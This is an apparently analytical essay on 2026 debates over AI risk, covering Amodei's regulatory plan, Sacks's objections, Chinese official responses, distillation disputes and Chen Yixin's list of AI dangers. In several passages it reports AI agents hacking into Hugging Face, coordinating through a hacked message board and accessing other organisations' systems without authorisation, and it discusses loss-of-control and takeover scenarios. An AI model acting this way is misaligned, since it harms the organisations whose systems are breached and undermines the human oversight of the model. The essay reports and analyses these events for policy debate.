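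On the remedy, Sacks told the labs the day after Amodei's essay that they could slow down whenever they liked and should stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) paraphrases him in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Conservatives liked the point, and Bolt (2026) presented it as exposing the labs' insincerity in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*.

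Nobody forces Anthropic to train its next model, but a lab that slows down alone loses customers and staff to those that don't. Other labs keep advancing the frontier, so its slowdown reduces the danger by much less than it reduces the lab's own output. The labs could avoid this by slowing down together, but they may need the government's help, because competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products risk breaking antitrust law. Altman also wanted help with international coordination, which no company can arrange by itself. Sacks is right, though, that a lab can do a good deal without being asked, and that the public may fairly doubt a company that says it is afraid but changes nothing.

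Sacks would rely on product liability rather than government approvals. Under product liability, a company pays for the harm its products cause. Constantin noted that the European Union is moving in the same direction, with strict liability rules that take effect on 9 December. Liability works fairly well for an incident like July's, because the victims are known, the damage was modest, and the company responsible can afford to pay.

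Sacks's remedy works much less well when the damage could exceed the company's value. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion runs a one per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would want the firm to spend up to that much on prevention. But the firm can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it has reason to spend no more than that. The hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei forecasts may already be more than a company could pay, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to sue. The remedy is adequate only if Sacks is also right that the worst outcomes won't happen.

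### The November plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's second essay, in November, turned the call for a slowdown into an outline for legislation. Amodei proposed five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators work inside the labs, as in his September plan.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
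5. The government helps pace the frontier, with the power to block training that is too risky.

The most unusual of these is the speed limit, which would make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it let a much stronger new model help build the next one. Recursive self-improvement is dangerous mainly because the cycle could become very short, and a compulsory wait would set a minimum length. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), but that would still allow 26. The wait limits how often models improve but not how much they improve each time, so a lab could respond by making bigger jumps. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as "much stronger".

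Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because of authoritarian states and partly because he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in a market, usually because those companies helped to write them. The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this idea in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Rules can protect large companies by imposing fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year whatever the size of the company, the expense would be trivial for a firm with $50 billion in revenue but would put a start-up earning $50 million out of business.

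This objection is to the remedy, and parts of the plan are vulnerable to it. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs. If officials can block a training run, companies that employ many lobbyists and former officials will find it easier to persuade them that a run is safe. Evaluators inside a lab can monitor models that stay on its servers, as Anthropic's do, but can do little about an open-weight model after release. A law designed around companies that keep their models on their own servers may end up treating companies that release open-weight models as a problem.

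The speed limit does not fit the charge well, because the leading companies would lose the most by waiting while others catch up. According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the rules would also apply only to frontier companies, so a small firm making tax software would not have to comply until it approached the frontier. Parekh describes the plan as a federal floor, not a ceiling, which presumably means that states could impose stricter rules. Companies that want protection from regulators usually ask Congress instead for one national standard that overrides state rules.

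Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. That is the company's own account, and it should be less persuasive than the 14-day wait, which requires Anthropic to give something up now. Whether the finished law amounts to capture will depend on which companies it covers, who appoints and pays the evaluators, and how a newcomer gets permission to train.

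Sacks's charge that regulation would entrench the leading companies also conflicts with one of Trump's. In the posts of 14 September, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can hardly both bankrupt the leading companies and entrench them. As for Trump's question, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". They may well have been right that it helped Philip Morris, but that does not change the fact that cigarettes cause cancer.

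Terry reported that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but Trump can still veto their bills.

### Timothy Noah: regulate, but don't let the labs write the rules

People on the left distrust the labs as well. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, though Trump had conceded three days earlier that some was needed. Noah also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. He shares Sacks's premise that companies will shape rules to suit themselves, but he wants someone else to write the rules, whereas Sacks wants fewer of them. Fear of regulatory capture therefore supports deregulation only if one also assumes that no legislature could write rules independently of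 the companies.

Noah accepts that there is something to regulate but objects to the proposed remedy, particularly to who designs it. The labs know far more than anyone else about what their unreleased models do, so Congress would lack important information if it refused to listen to them. It could take their evidence without letting them draft the bill, as legislators try to do with banks and drug companies, with mixed success. Outside evaluators would make this easier, because Congress could question someone who has examined the models and has no shares in the company.

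### Whether a commercial motive discredits a warning

Ethan Zuckerman, an American scholar of digital media, raised two suspicions about the panic but left both open in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, an essay for the British magazine Prospect on 21 September. He asked whether the panic was "critihype", a covert advertisement in which a company boasts of its product's power by warning against it, or whether Anthropic and OpenAI were stalling while they looked for a viable way to make money before listing on the stock market.

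Amodei partly supports the first suspicion. He says he has told recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, so that those companies would copy it, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. He offers this as proof that good behaviour spreads, but by his account it also means that a reputation for caution is good for business.

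Even if the suspicion is correct, a commercial motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it gives nobody a reason to think the danger less likely. A reader might start out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that AI is as dangerous as Anthropic claims. If the company would have issued the same warning whether or not the danger was real, because warnings help sales, the reader should stay at 5 per cent. If Anthropic is three times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real as when it is not, the reader should move to about 14 per cent. Going below 5 per cent would require evidence about AI itself.

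It is better to look for evidence that does not depend on trusting the companies' judgement. OpenAI's agents did get into Hugging Face, whose staff had their own reasons to care whether it happened. Mascellino adds that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own. These admissions invite lawsuits and regulation, which makes them a risky way to advertise, though they could still be read as boasts.

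Sceptics can have financial motives too. Huang has described the risks of AI as overblown, and his company, Nvidia, sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Share prices slipped on 14 September, when investors began to take the possibility of a slower buildout seriously. If a financial interest were enough to refute a speaker, we would have to dismiss Huang's reassurances as well as Amodei's warnings.

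### Zuckerman on the harm already here

Zuckerman spent most of his essay on what AI is doing to informed democracy. He wrote that people should pay attention to this too, whatever the chance that machines will soon exterminate him. His evidence is "State media control influences large language models", a study by American social scientists published in Nature. It found that models of all kinds, including Claude, ChatGPT and Chinese models, repeated Chinese government propaganda, especially in answer to questions in Chinese.

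The American models became biased without any censor interfering. The researchers examined the text collections that developers use for training and found more than ten times as many documents from Chinese state media as from Chinese Wikipedia or the commercial encyclopedia of the Chinese company Baidu. A model trained on such a collection picks up the government's phrases and then its opinions. The effect extended to Japanese and Korean, which share some written elements with Chinese, and the researchers also found biased answers in English.

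This is an argument about priorities, and it does not contradict any of the three claims about danger, timing and remedy. Researchers have measured the harm happening now, whereas nobody can measure the chance of extinction. Zuckerman asks only for attention to both. Other writers go further and argue that talk of extinction hides present harms, which assumes that concern about one leaves less for the other. The autumn of 2026 offers little support for that assumption. While the warnings dominated the news, Americans in both parties went on objecting to data centres over farmland, water and electricity bills, and made them a major issue in the midterm elections.

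A person who fears extinction would probably reply that a one-in-ten chance of everyone's death outweighs slanted answers about Chinese politics, even if the slant is certain. That is true if the estimate is anywhere near right. A less combative reply is that Zuckerman's example is a small, well-documented case of developers failing to control what a model learns, which is one of the steps in Hubinger's argument. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably did not intend their models to favour the Chinese Communist Party, and it took outside researchers to show that the models did. The same auditors could look for both problems, though a slowdown without auditing would do nothing about propaganda.

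### Doubts about the technology itself

Some sceptics think the forecast misunderstands what AI is. David Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, a post on his blog of translations from Chinese, guessed that people treat AI as an intelligence because the mathematics is too hard for most of them, and thinking of it as a kind of person makes it easier to understand and sell. He prefers to call it an impressive tool for assisting human intelligence. If he is right, the danger largely disappears, because a tool has no aims of its own.

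He may well be right about why people talk as they do, but people can believe something true for a poor reason. Safety depends on how the systems behave, and they can do damage whether or not anyone calls them intelligent. In July, as Zuckerman recounts, dozens of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board they had hacked.

Describing AI as an assistant also understates what it can do. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for discovering algorithms, had found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, which dated from 1969, needed 49. AI has improved a great deal since then, so it is no longer plausible that it can only rearrange what people already know. It might still be much worse at AI research than at mathematics, where a computer can check each step of a proof at almost no cost.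 Testing an idea about how to train a better model can take weeks and a great deal of expensive hardware, and a smarter AI would not make that hardware run faster. That is a serious reason to expect recursive self-improvement to go more slowly than Amodei fears.

Slower progress would make the timing of the warnings less plausible, especially Coxon's date of 2030. It would also weaken the case for a slowdown, because researchers with decades to solve alignment would have less need for extra time.

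But doubts about speed do not settle how likely extinction is. A sceptic might put the chance of runaway self-improvement within ten years at only one in five. If half of such runaways ended in extinction, that alone would produce Hubinger's 10 per cent, and if one in ten did, it would produce 2 per cent. The sceptic and Hubinger could agree about the speed of progress and still give very different odds of extinction, because the larger uncertainty is whether people would keep control of such a system. Amodei's forecast for 2027 requires much less than runaway self-improvement, since a swarm of agents could take over a great many computers even if breaking in were the only thing it did better than every human expert.

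## China's Foreign Ministry and the Global Times reject "fearmongering"

On 14 September, the day Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, a reporter in Beijing asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, about Amodei's essay. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI and served no one's interest, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The question and the Chinese wording suggest that Guo was objecting to something other than the fear of an AI takeover, although the quotation alone makes him sound as dismissive as Trump.

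### What Guo was answering

Amodei's essay was mostly about slowing down AI, but he also wrote that a "Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. He asked Washington to keep withholding advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Stan (2026) noted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Yet Amodei accepted that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

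Chinese outlets gave different accounts of the reporter's question. According to Yicai's *Spreading Threat Narratives Will Only Disrupt Global AI Governance* (2026), which relayed the state broadcaster, it concerned American AI companies calling China's AI development a threat to the United States. In *Spreading AI Threat Narratives Is in No One's Interest*, written by Wu and Cao (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, the question opens with the call by Amodei, Altman and Musk for a slowdown. Both accounts could be accurate if the reporter began with the slowdown and went on to China.

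The Chinese phrase translated as "fearmongering" means roughly "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Chinese officials often use this language when someone describes China as the threat. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) applied the phrase "China threat" to Amodei's remarks the same day. In Xinhua's headline, Guo objects to "AI threat narratives", which could include warnings about AI in general. It seems more likely that he was objecting to descriptions of China as the threat, because "confrontation and vicious competition" describes how a rival behaves and has little to do with whether a forecast is right.

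In the quoted reply, Guo said that AI affected the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should help make it open, inclusive and beneficial, but did not say whether it could escape human control. Someone who expected extinction or someone who found the idea absurd could have given the same reply. China's Framework 3.0, released the same day, does discuss AI exceeding human control.

A Bloomberg reporter tried again on 15 September, asking Guo to elaborate and to say how China assessed risks such as AI-made biological weapons. The Chinese news site Guancha reported that Guo had "noted" the remarks by people in the American industry. *AI Development and Governance Need True Multilateralism* (Shao and Wu, 2026) led with his call for "true multilateralism". Chinese diplomats generally use this term for decisions made in bodies such as the United Nations rather than in groups of American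 allies. Guo's call is an objection to who makes the rules, and people who disagree about that can still agree about the danger.

### The Global Times editorial

The Global Times, a state-run tabloid, is usually blunter than the ministry. Its editorial of 13 September called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Chinese text says he wants to hold China back first and only then seek a conditional joint slowdown. The measures it lists are a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on distillation, and protection of American models' weights (their trained parameters) from theft.

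The editorial also concedes that rapid progress in AI "has indeed" brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and calls this a problem facing all humanity. It gives no probability or date, so it doesn't endorse Hubinger's ten per cent. It disputes Amodei's motive and remedy, but it is closer to him on the danger than Trump was in his hoax posts.

The editorial also argues that excluding China would "significantly increase" the costs of trial and error and the "risks of loss of control", in the translation given by The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). It does not explain how, but presumably labs that cannot talk to one another will repeat one another's mistakes and fail to pass on warnings. That is a reasonable argument against isolating Chinese researchers, but a weak one against chip controls, because a lab with fewer chips can train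 fewer very large models and so has fewer chances to lose control of one.

The three measures are quite different, though the editorial treats them as parts of a single plan to contain China. Nobody can withdraw a stolen model from the thief's computers, so anyone worried about loss of control should want all labs, including Chinese ones, to guard their weights. Chip controls deprive China of something it could otherwise buy, and they need the most justification.

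### Why Amodei joins a slowdown to chip controls

Pieced together from the essay, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. It would be very dangerous for an authoritarian China to lead in AI.
2. If American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, China will eventually take the lead.
3. Controls on chips, distillation and theft slow Chinese labs.
4. The controls therefore let American labs slow down for longer without losing the lead.
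5. A global slowdown needs China's cooperation, which the United States should seek while it is still ahead.

A hypothetical example shows how the fourth step follows from the second and third. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and cut their speed by a third, while Chinese labs keep their current pace. The lead shrinks by a third of a month every month and is gone after 27 months. If the controls slow Chinese labs by a sixth, the lead lasts 54 months. If the controls slow Chinese labs by a third, the lead does not shrink.

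But Amodei wants more than this. The Global Times quoted his hope that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. If the lead is to widen while American labs slow down, Chinese labs must slow down even more. The safety argument justifies keeping enough of a lead to make a slowdown possible, and a wider lead would allow more time. Beijing has good reason to ask how wide the lead should be, because the safety argument does not settle that.

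The first premise is a judgement about political power that Amodei held long before September. In May Anthropic published a paper on two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compared the company's beliefs about that competition to religious dogma, held with unfounded confidence and regardless of contrary evidence. It is reasonable to fear what an authoritarian government would do with very powerful AI, but this fear, like the argument that China will build it anyway, depends on that government being able to control the AI.

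The evidence on whether chip controls work is mixed. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the AI gap with the United States. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July 2026 the company was warning that Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly, even though the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips for nearly four years. This doesn't prove that the restrictions failed, because the gap might have closed even faster without them.

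China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) argued in August that such measures were losing their effect because openly shared algorithms spread far more easily than hardware. If so, the controls also do China less harm, and Beijing has less to complain about. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) described a Chinese industry that was working around its shortage of computing power. Companies would hardly do this if the shortage weren't holding them back. The controls probably do slow Chinese labs, but nobody has shown by how much.

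### The dispute over distillation

A company can distil a rival's model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the benefit of the rival's computing power without buying the chips. The American government had been complaining about this for months. Fudan University's account of the year's disputes cites a White House memorandum accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Guo called American accusations about AI labs' intellectual property "utterly groundless" on 24 April, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

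In a joint advisory on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT, and recommended defences to American companies. The Next Web reported that the advisory named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

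China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). According to ABC News, the ministry dismissed the claims as groundless, said that many AI companies commonly used distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. Stan reported that the ministry had called Amodei's essay "further proof" of American technological hegemony, but that remark was more likely about the advisory, since the ministry's statement came out three days before the essay.

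Calling the accusations "groundless" denies the conduct, or at least any malice in it, while saying "everyone does it" excuses it. The second defence is partly right. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters reported that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. China Daily's headline accused Washington of blaming China while distilling Chinese models. But DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under a licence that expressly allowed distillation, so an American company that distilled it had permission.

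Another argument against distillation concerns safety. A model trained on another model's answers to programming questions may learn to program without learning when to refuse, because the developer who collects the answers can leave out the refusals. The Chinese company could add its own safeguards, though, so this is a reason to test distilled models but doesn't prove that they are dangerous.

The dispute matters more for Amodei's second premise, that China will take the lead if American labs slow down. Reuters quoted one unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese labs depend heavily on American progress, and a slowdown in America would slow them too, because distillation is a good way to catch up with a stronger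 model but a poor way to overtake it. Americans who attribute most of China's progress to distillation therefore have less reason to fear that China would race ahead during a slowdown.

### Whether the safety case is a pretext

Beijing's inference, as the Global Times presented it in the editorial and in a longer report, also has several steps:

1. Amodei asks the United States to hold back China's AI.
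2. His company would profit from this.
3. Someone who sincerely feared a danger to all humanity would cooperate with China instead of trying to contain it.
4. His talk of safety is therefore a cover for containment.

The first premise is true, and Amodei does not hide it. There is also good evidence for the second. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that when people see AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026) made a similar point from the United States in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Anthropic was already winning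 the race and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf granted, at least for argument's sake, that Amodei's concern was genuine.

The inference fails at the third premise. A person can believe both that AI may escape control and that an authoritarian government should not be the first to have it. Amodei defended the second belief well before he came to favour a slowdown. He discussed his essay on export controls with ChinaTalk after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. According to Chhabra, Anthropic has also refused since September 2025 to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from countries such as China, and it must have lost customers as a result. If Amodei had only wanted to contain China, he could have kept asking for export controls without proposing to slow his own company and let in outside evaluators.

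He wanted the chip controls before he wanted a slowdown, so fear of runaway AI cannot be his only reason for them, and he would probably still want them without it. Readers can so accept his account of the July intrusion and his case for a slowdown but reject his policy on chips. Liu Shaoshan seems to have made the same distinction, since he told the Global Times that the long-term risks should be taken seriously.

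The danger does not make Amodei's proposal fair. China objected on similar grounds to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and barred all other members from having them. Beijing denounced the treaty as discriminatory and did not join until 1992, even though China was one of the five. The treaty was unequal, but the spread of nuclear weapons was still dangerous. Amodei's plan would put China at a disadvantage, so China has more reason to refuse it than it had to refuse the treaty.

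Distrust of Anthropic in China extends beyond officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that circulated widely in September. Liu wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and wrote "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that." He broke off one thought with a remark about the censors, so the post does not read like an official line. He expected the systems he was building to take over his own work, but gave the familiar reason for continuing that other companies would carry on if he stopped. Amodei needs people like Liu to believe that a slowdown would not simply leave Anthropic on top, and the China passages of the essay make that harder.

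### What cooperation could mean without chips

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress. These aims don't strictly contradict each other, because governments often apply pressure before they negotiate. In 1979 NATO decided to station new missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting them. The Soviets walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983, but in 1987 they signed a treaty with the United States abolishing that class of weapon. The policy worked but took eight years, and Amodei thinks the decisive period for AI is the next three to five.

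Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis, told the Associated Press that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a "tech chokepoint" over it. If Washington wants China's help with frontier AI safety while denying it the computing power to build such AI, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Some kinds of cooperation are compatible with chip controls. Labs could exchange warnings about agents, as Thorbecke wants, without either country having to give up its place in the race.

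A joint slowdown is much harder to combine with the export controls. China would have to agree to stay behind while the United States tried to widen its lead. Inspectors would also have to verify the slowdown, and large stocks of advanced chips are among the few things they could count. Companies that have smuggled their chips, or rent them abroad through an intermediary, have a strong reason to hide them. Stricter controls might leave China with fewer chips but make it harder to find out where they are and what they are used for. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, which would give Beijing a reason to reveal its data centres. But an administration that regards the controls as essential to keeping its lead would be reluctant to make that offer.

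Beijing had already set a condition for talks that was unrelated to chips. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, said that before any "substantive" talks the United States must prove that its AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Two weeks later Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The promise goes some way towards meeting the account's demand, although it covers only Anthropic. The Global Times editorial did not mention Amodei's promise.

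## The state security minister's essay on what China fears from AI

On Sunday 13 September, the same day as the Global Times editorial, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. He wrote about spies, hackers and people who spread political rumours. None of the six dangers he listed involves an AI system escaping its makers' control.

Chen's ministry does work that the United States divides between the CIA and the counter-intelligence side of the FBI. It dates from 1983, according to China Leadership Monitor, and under Xi Jinping counter-espionage and "political security" have become prominent parts of Chinese government. Political security means, above all, keeping the Communist Party in power. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the ministry also oversees the secret police.

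The essay appeared in China Cyberspace, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and much of AI. In the English translation Cowhig posted that day, the first half of the title is "Comprehensively Build a Strong Security Barrier for Artificial Intelligence". The essay opens with Xi's guidance on AI, which makes innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

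Chen was probably not replying to the Americans. Amodei's essay came out at ten on Saturday night, Beijing time, and a minister's article for an official magazine takes longer than a day to write and clear. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reported that Chen had also written for the same magazine in September 2025. National Cybersecurity Week, an annual event, opened the day after his new essay appeared. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) put the two stories under one headline, but they are better read separately.

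### The six dangers

The financial website JRJ reprinted Chen's list in Chinese. In his order, the dangers are:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" against China.
2. AI makes cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more automatic.
3. Foreign spies use AI to gather secrets, and careless Chinese users give secrets away by entering them into foreign AI products.
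4. Some countries monopolise the technology through export controls, blacklists and closed models.
5. Opaque or biased algorithms unsettle society, and the law can't keep up.
6. AI is changing how wars are fought, as in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

Cognitive warfare means trying to change what an opponent's population believes and how it reasons. AI helps mainly by making propaganda more varied. Older propaganda accounts often posted the same sentences thousands of times, which made them easy to find and delete. A language model can give every account its own style and opinions at almost no cost. Cowhig cites networks of such accounts as one way AI could threaten the Party's ideological control and hold on power.

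The mechanism is plausible, but Chen cites no campaign in which anyone has used it against China. He says that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June, but this is irrelevant because a fake video can deceive people who don't use AI. The research that Zuckerman cited in September found American models repeating Chinese state propaganda, which is influence in the opposite direction.

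Thorbecke called deepfakes and influence operations Beijing's "top concern" because Chen put them first. The order is only limited evidence of his priorities, because official doctrine treats political security as the foundation of national security, and Chen would probably put it first in any list. In his 2025 article, he called foreign suppression of China's cyber industry the greatest external risk. In an earlier article, which Liu covered for the South China Morning Post, he called an attack on critical infrastructure the "biggest hidden risk".

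Many of these fears are also older than the current models. In April Chen published a list of threats to China in general, which Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarised. The list included foreign-backed subversion, coercion by a hegemonic power, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. All four reappear in the September essay, now linked to AI. The item on monopoly amounts to a complaint about American trade policy, perhaps a fair one, but China would still face the other five dangers if it could buy all the chips it wanted.

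### Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber and Chinese infrastructure

Chen is most specific about cyberattacks. He names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed Mythos in April and that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank widely regarded as an arm of Chen's ministry, so the ministry had presumably been thinking about Mythos for months.

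Chen argues that AI now lets some countries and organisations find flaws in bulk, link them automatically into a route through a system's defences, and complete complicated attacks. Because this takes less skill and money than before, more people can do it. He concludes that China's critical information infrastructure, including the networks behind power, banking and transport, is at serious risk.

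According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chen said the models themselves could pose this risk. In the Chinese text, he uses the models to show how far the technology has come and says the danger comes from whoever has such abilities. As Martin pointed out, Chen did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China.

Chen is right about the capability, and Western governments agree with him. Martin notes that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of vulnerabilities then reached record levels, but attacks had not risen to match by mid-September. Defenders may have fixed the flaws in time, or attackers may have been slow to use them or may not have been caught yet.

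Chen leaves out China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies. Days before his essay appeared, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for vulnerabilities. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. An American official could have written almost the same paragraph about China, with better evidence of actual misuse.

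### WeWorm

The WeChat demonstration that Thorbecke presented as a model of cooperation also shows what such an attack might do to ordinary people in China. Calif, a small security company in Palo Alto, created the demonstration, called WeWorm. Its program could take complete control of an account within seconds, and the victim would have had little reason to suspect anything.

More than a billion people use WeChat to talk, pay for things and run businesses. A worm, which is a program that spreads from one victim to the next, can quickly turn a flaw in the app into a national problem. If each captured account led to ten new ones, the ninth round of infections would reach a billion accounts. Real worms slow down because many contacts overlap and engineers respond, but the engineers would have to start in the first few rounds.

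Such an attack would combine Chen's first three dangers. The hacker would get people's private messages and could also send a rumour from accounts their friends trust. People are much more likely to believe a fake video of a bank closing its doors if it comes from a sister than from a stranger, and if enough of them withdrew their savings, the bank could be forced to close.

Tencent fixed the flaws soon after Calif reported them. The episode proves that the exposure was real, but it is not evidence that hostile forces had found the same flaws or that AI would have looked for them without being asked.

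Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, wrote that blaming AI and curtailing its development would be "the wrong lesson", because the flaws already existed and AI can help find and fix them. A security firm has an obvious interest in this view, but it is largely correct for WeChat, because Tencent controls the app and can send a fix to every user. A power station or hospital, however, may run software for twenty years and be unable to shut it down for an update. Those systems are much more like the infrastructure Chen is worried about, and finding more flaws in them helps attackers first.

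### People against the state, AI against people

Thorbecke wrote that Chen's essay "doesn't mention human extinction", and his list of dangers includes neither extinction nor an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. Chen comes closest to the latter when he discusses "Lobster", the Chinese nickname for the OpenClaw agent. But he fears that outsiders could take remote control of users' devices or that private information could leak, so the threat still comes from people. His item on social governance mentions automated decisions, but his concern there is how to determine who is responsible for them.

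Hubinger and Amodei warn that an AI system could have aims nobody gave it, and that even well-meaning operators could lose control. The dangers Chen describes, by contrast, involve an enemy. A perfectly obedient AI would make most of them worse, because it would, for example, write rumours for whoever controlled it.

One of Chen's own figures gives him reason to worry about both. He puts China's AI use at more than 140 trillion tokens a day, a token being a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. With 500 million users, that is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, roughly the length of a long novel. People do not read or type that much, so a large share presumably comes from software that calls models automatically, including AI agents.

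The omission probably reflects Chen's job more than the Chinese leadership's views, because an intelligence minister deals with enemies and would naturally write about AI as something they use. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) concludes more broadly that the Party worries above all about holding on to political power, and that Chinese leaders have kept quiet about AI development running out of control.

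The first part is probably right, but the second goes too far. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi called for preventing misuse and for keeping AI under human control in the same sentence. Two days later, Xinhua wrote in a commentary about stopping AI from getting out of control and turning against human welfare. On 6 August People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, wrote that models had carried out the whole OpenAI intrusion without instructions and that governance had not kept up. The day after Chen's essay, his publisher, the Cyberspace Administration, released Framework 3.0, which treats loss of control as a core risk.

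Both dangers are therefore official priorities in China. But the state has much more experience with hostile people than with software that disobeys instructions, and a ministry with decades of practice, a large staff and legal powers will find it easier to act against hostile people. The Chinese phrase officials use for the goal, "secure and controllable", blurs the difference, because it can mean control by people over machines, by China over its supply chain, or by the state over what people say. In 2014, rules for Chinese banks used it to favour technology that did not depend on foreign suppliers.

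### Precautions against both dangers, and against dissent

Chen called for rapidly building a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, tied this to the modernisation of national security under the current five-year plan. He also wanted international cooperation and, Martin reports, wider access to AI for developing countries. He wanted development to continue with stronger security, and none of these proposals amounts to a slowdown.

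These are goals more than measures. Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, described in more detail what such a system might contain in People's Daily on 1 December. Zhang listed deepfakes and loss of control together as risks, and proposed tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, close monitoring and audit trails for high-risk systems, human backup, tools for tracing AI-made content, and emergency drills. Zhang does not set national policy, but these proposals are familiar in Chinese AI governance and can be judged individually.

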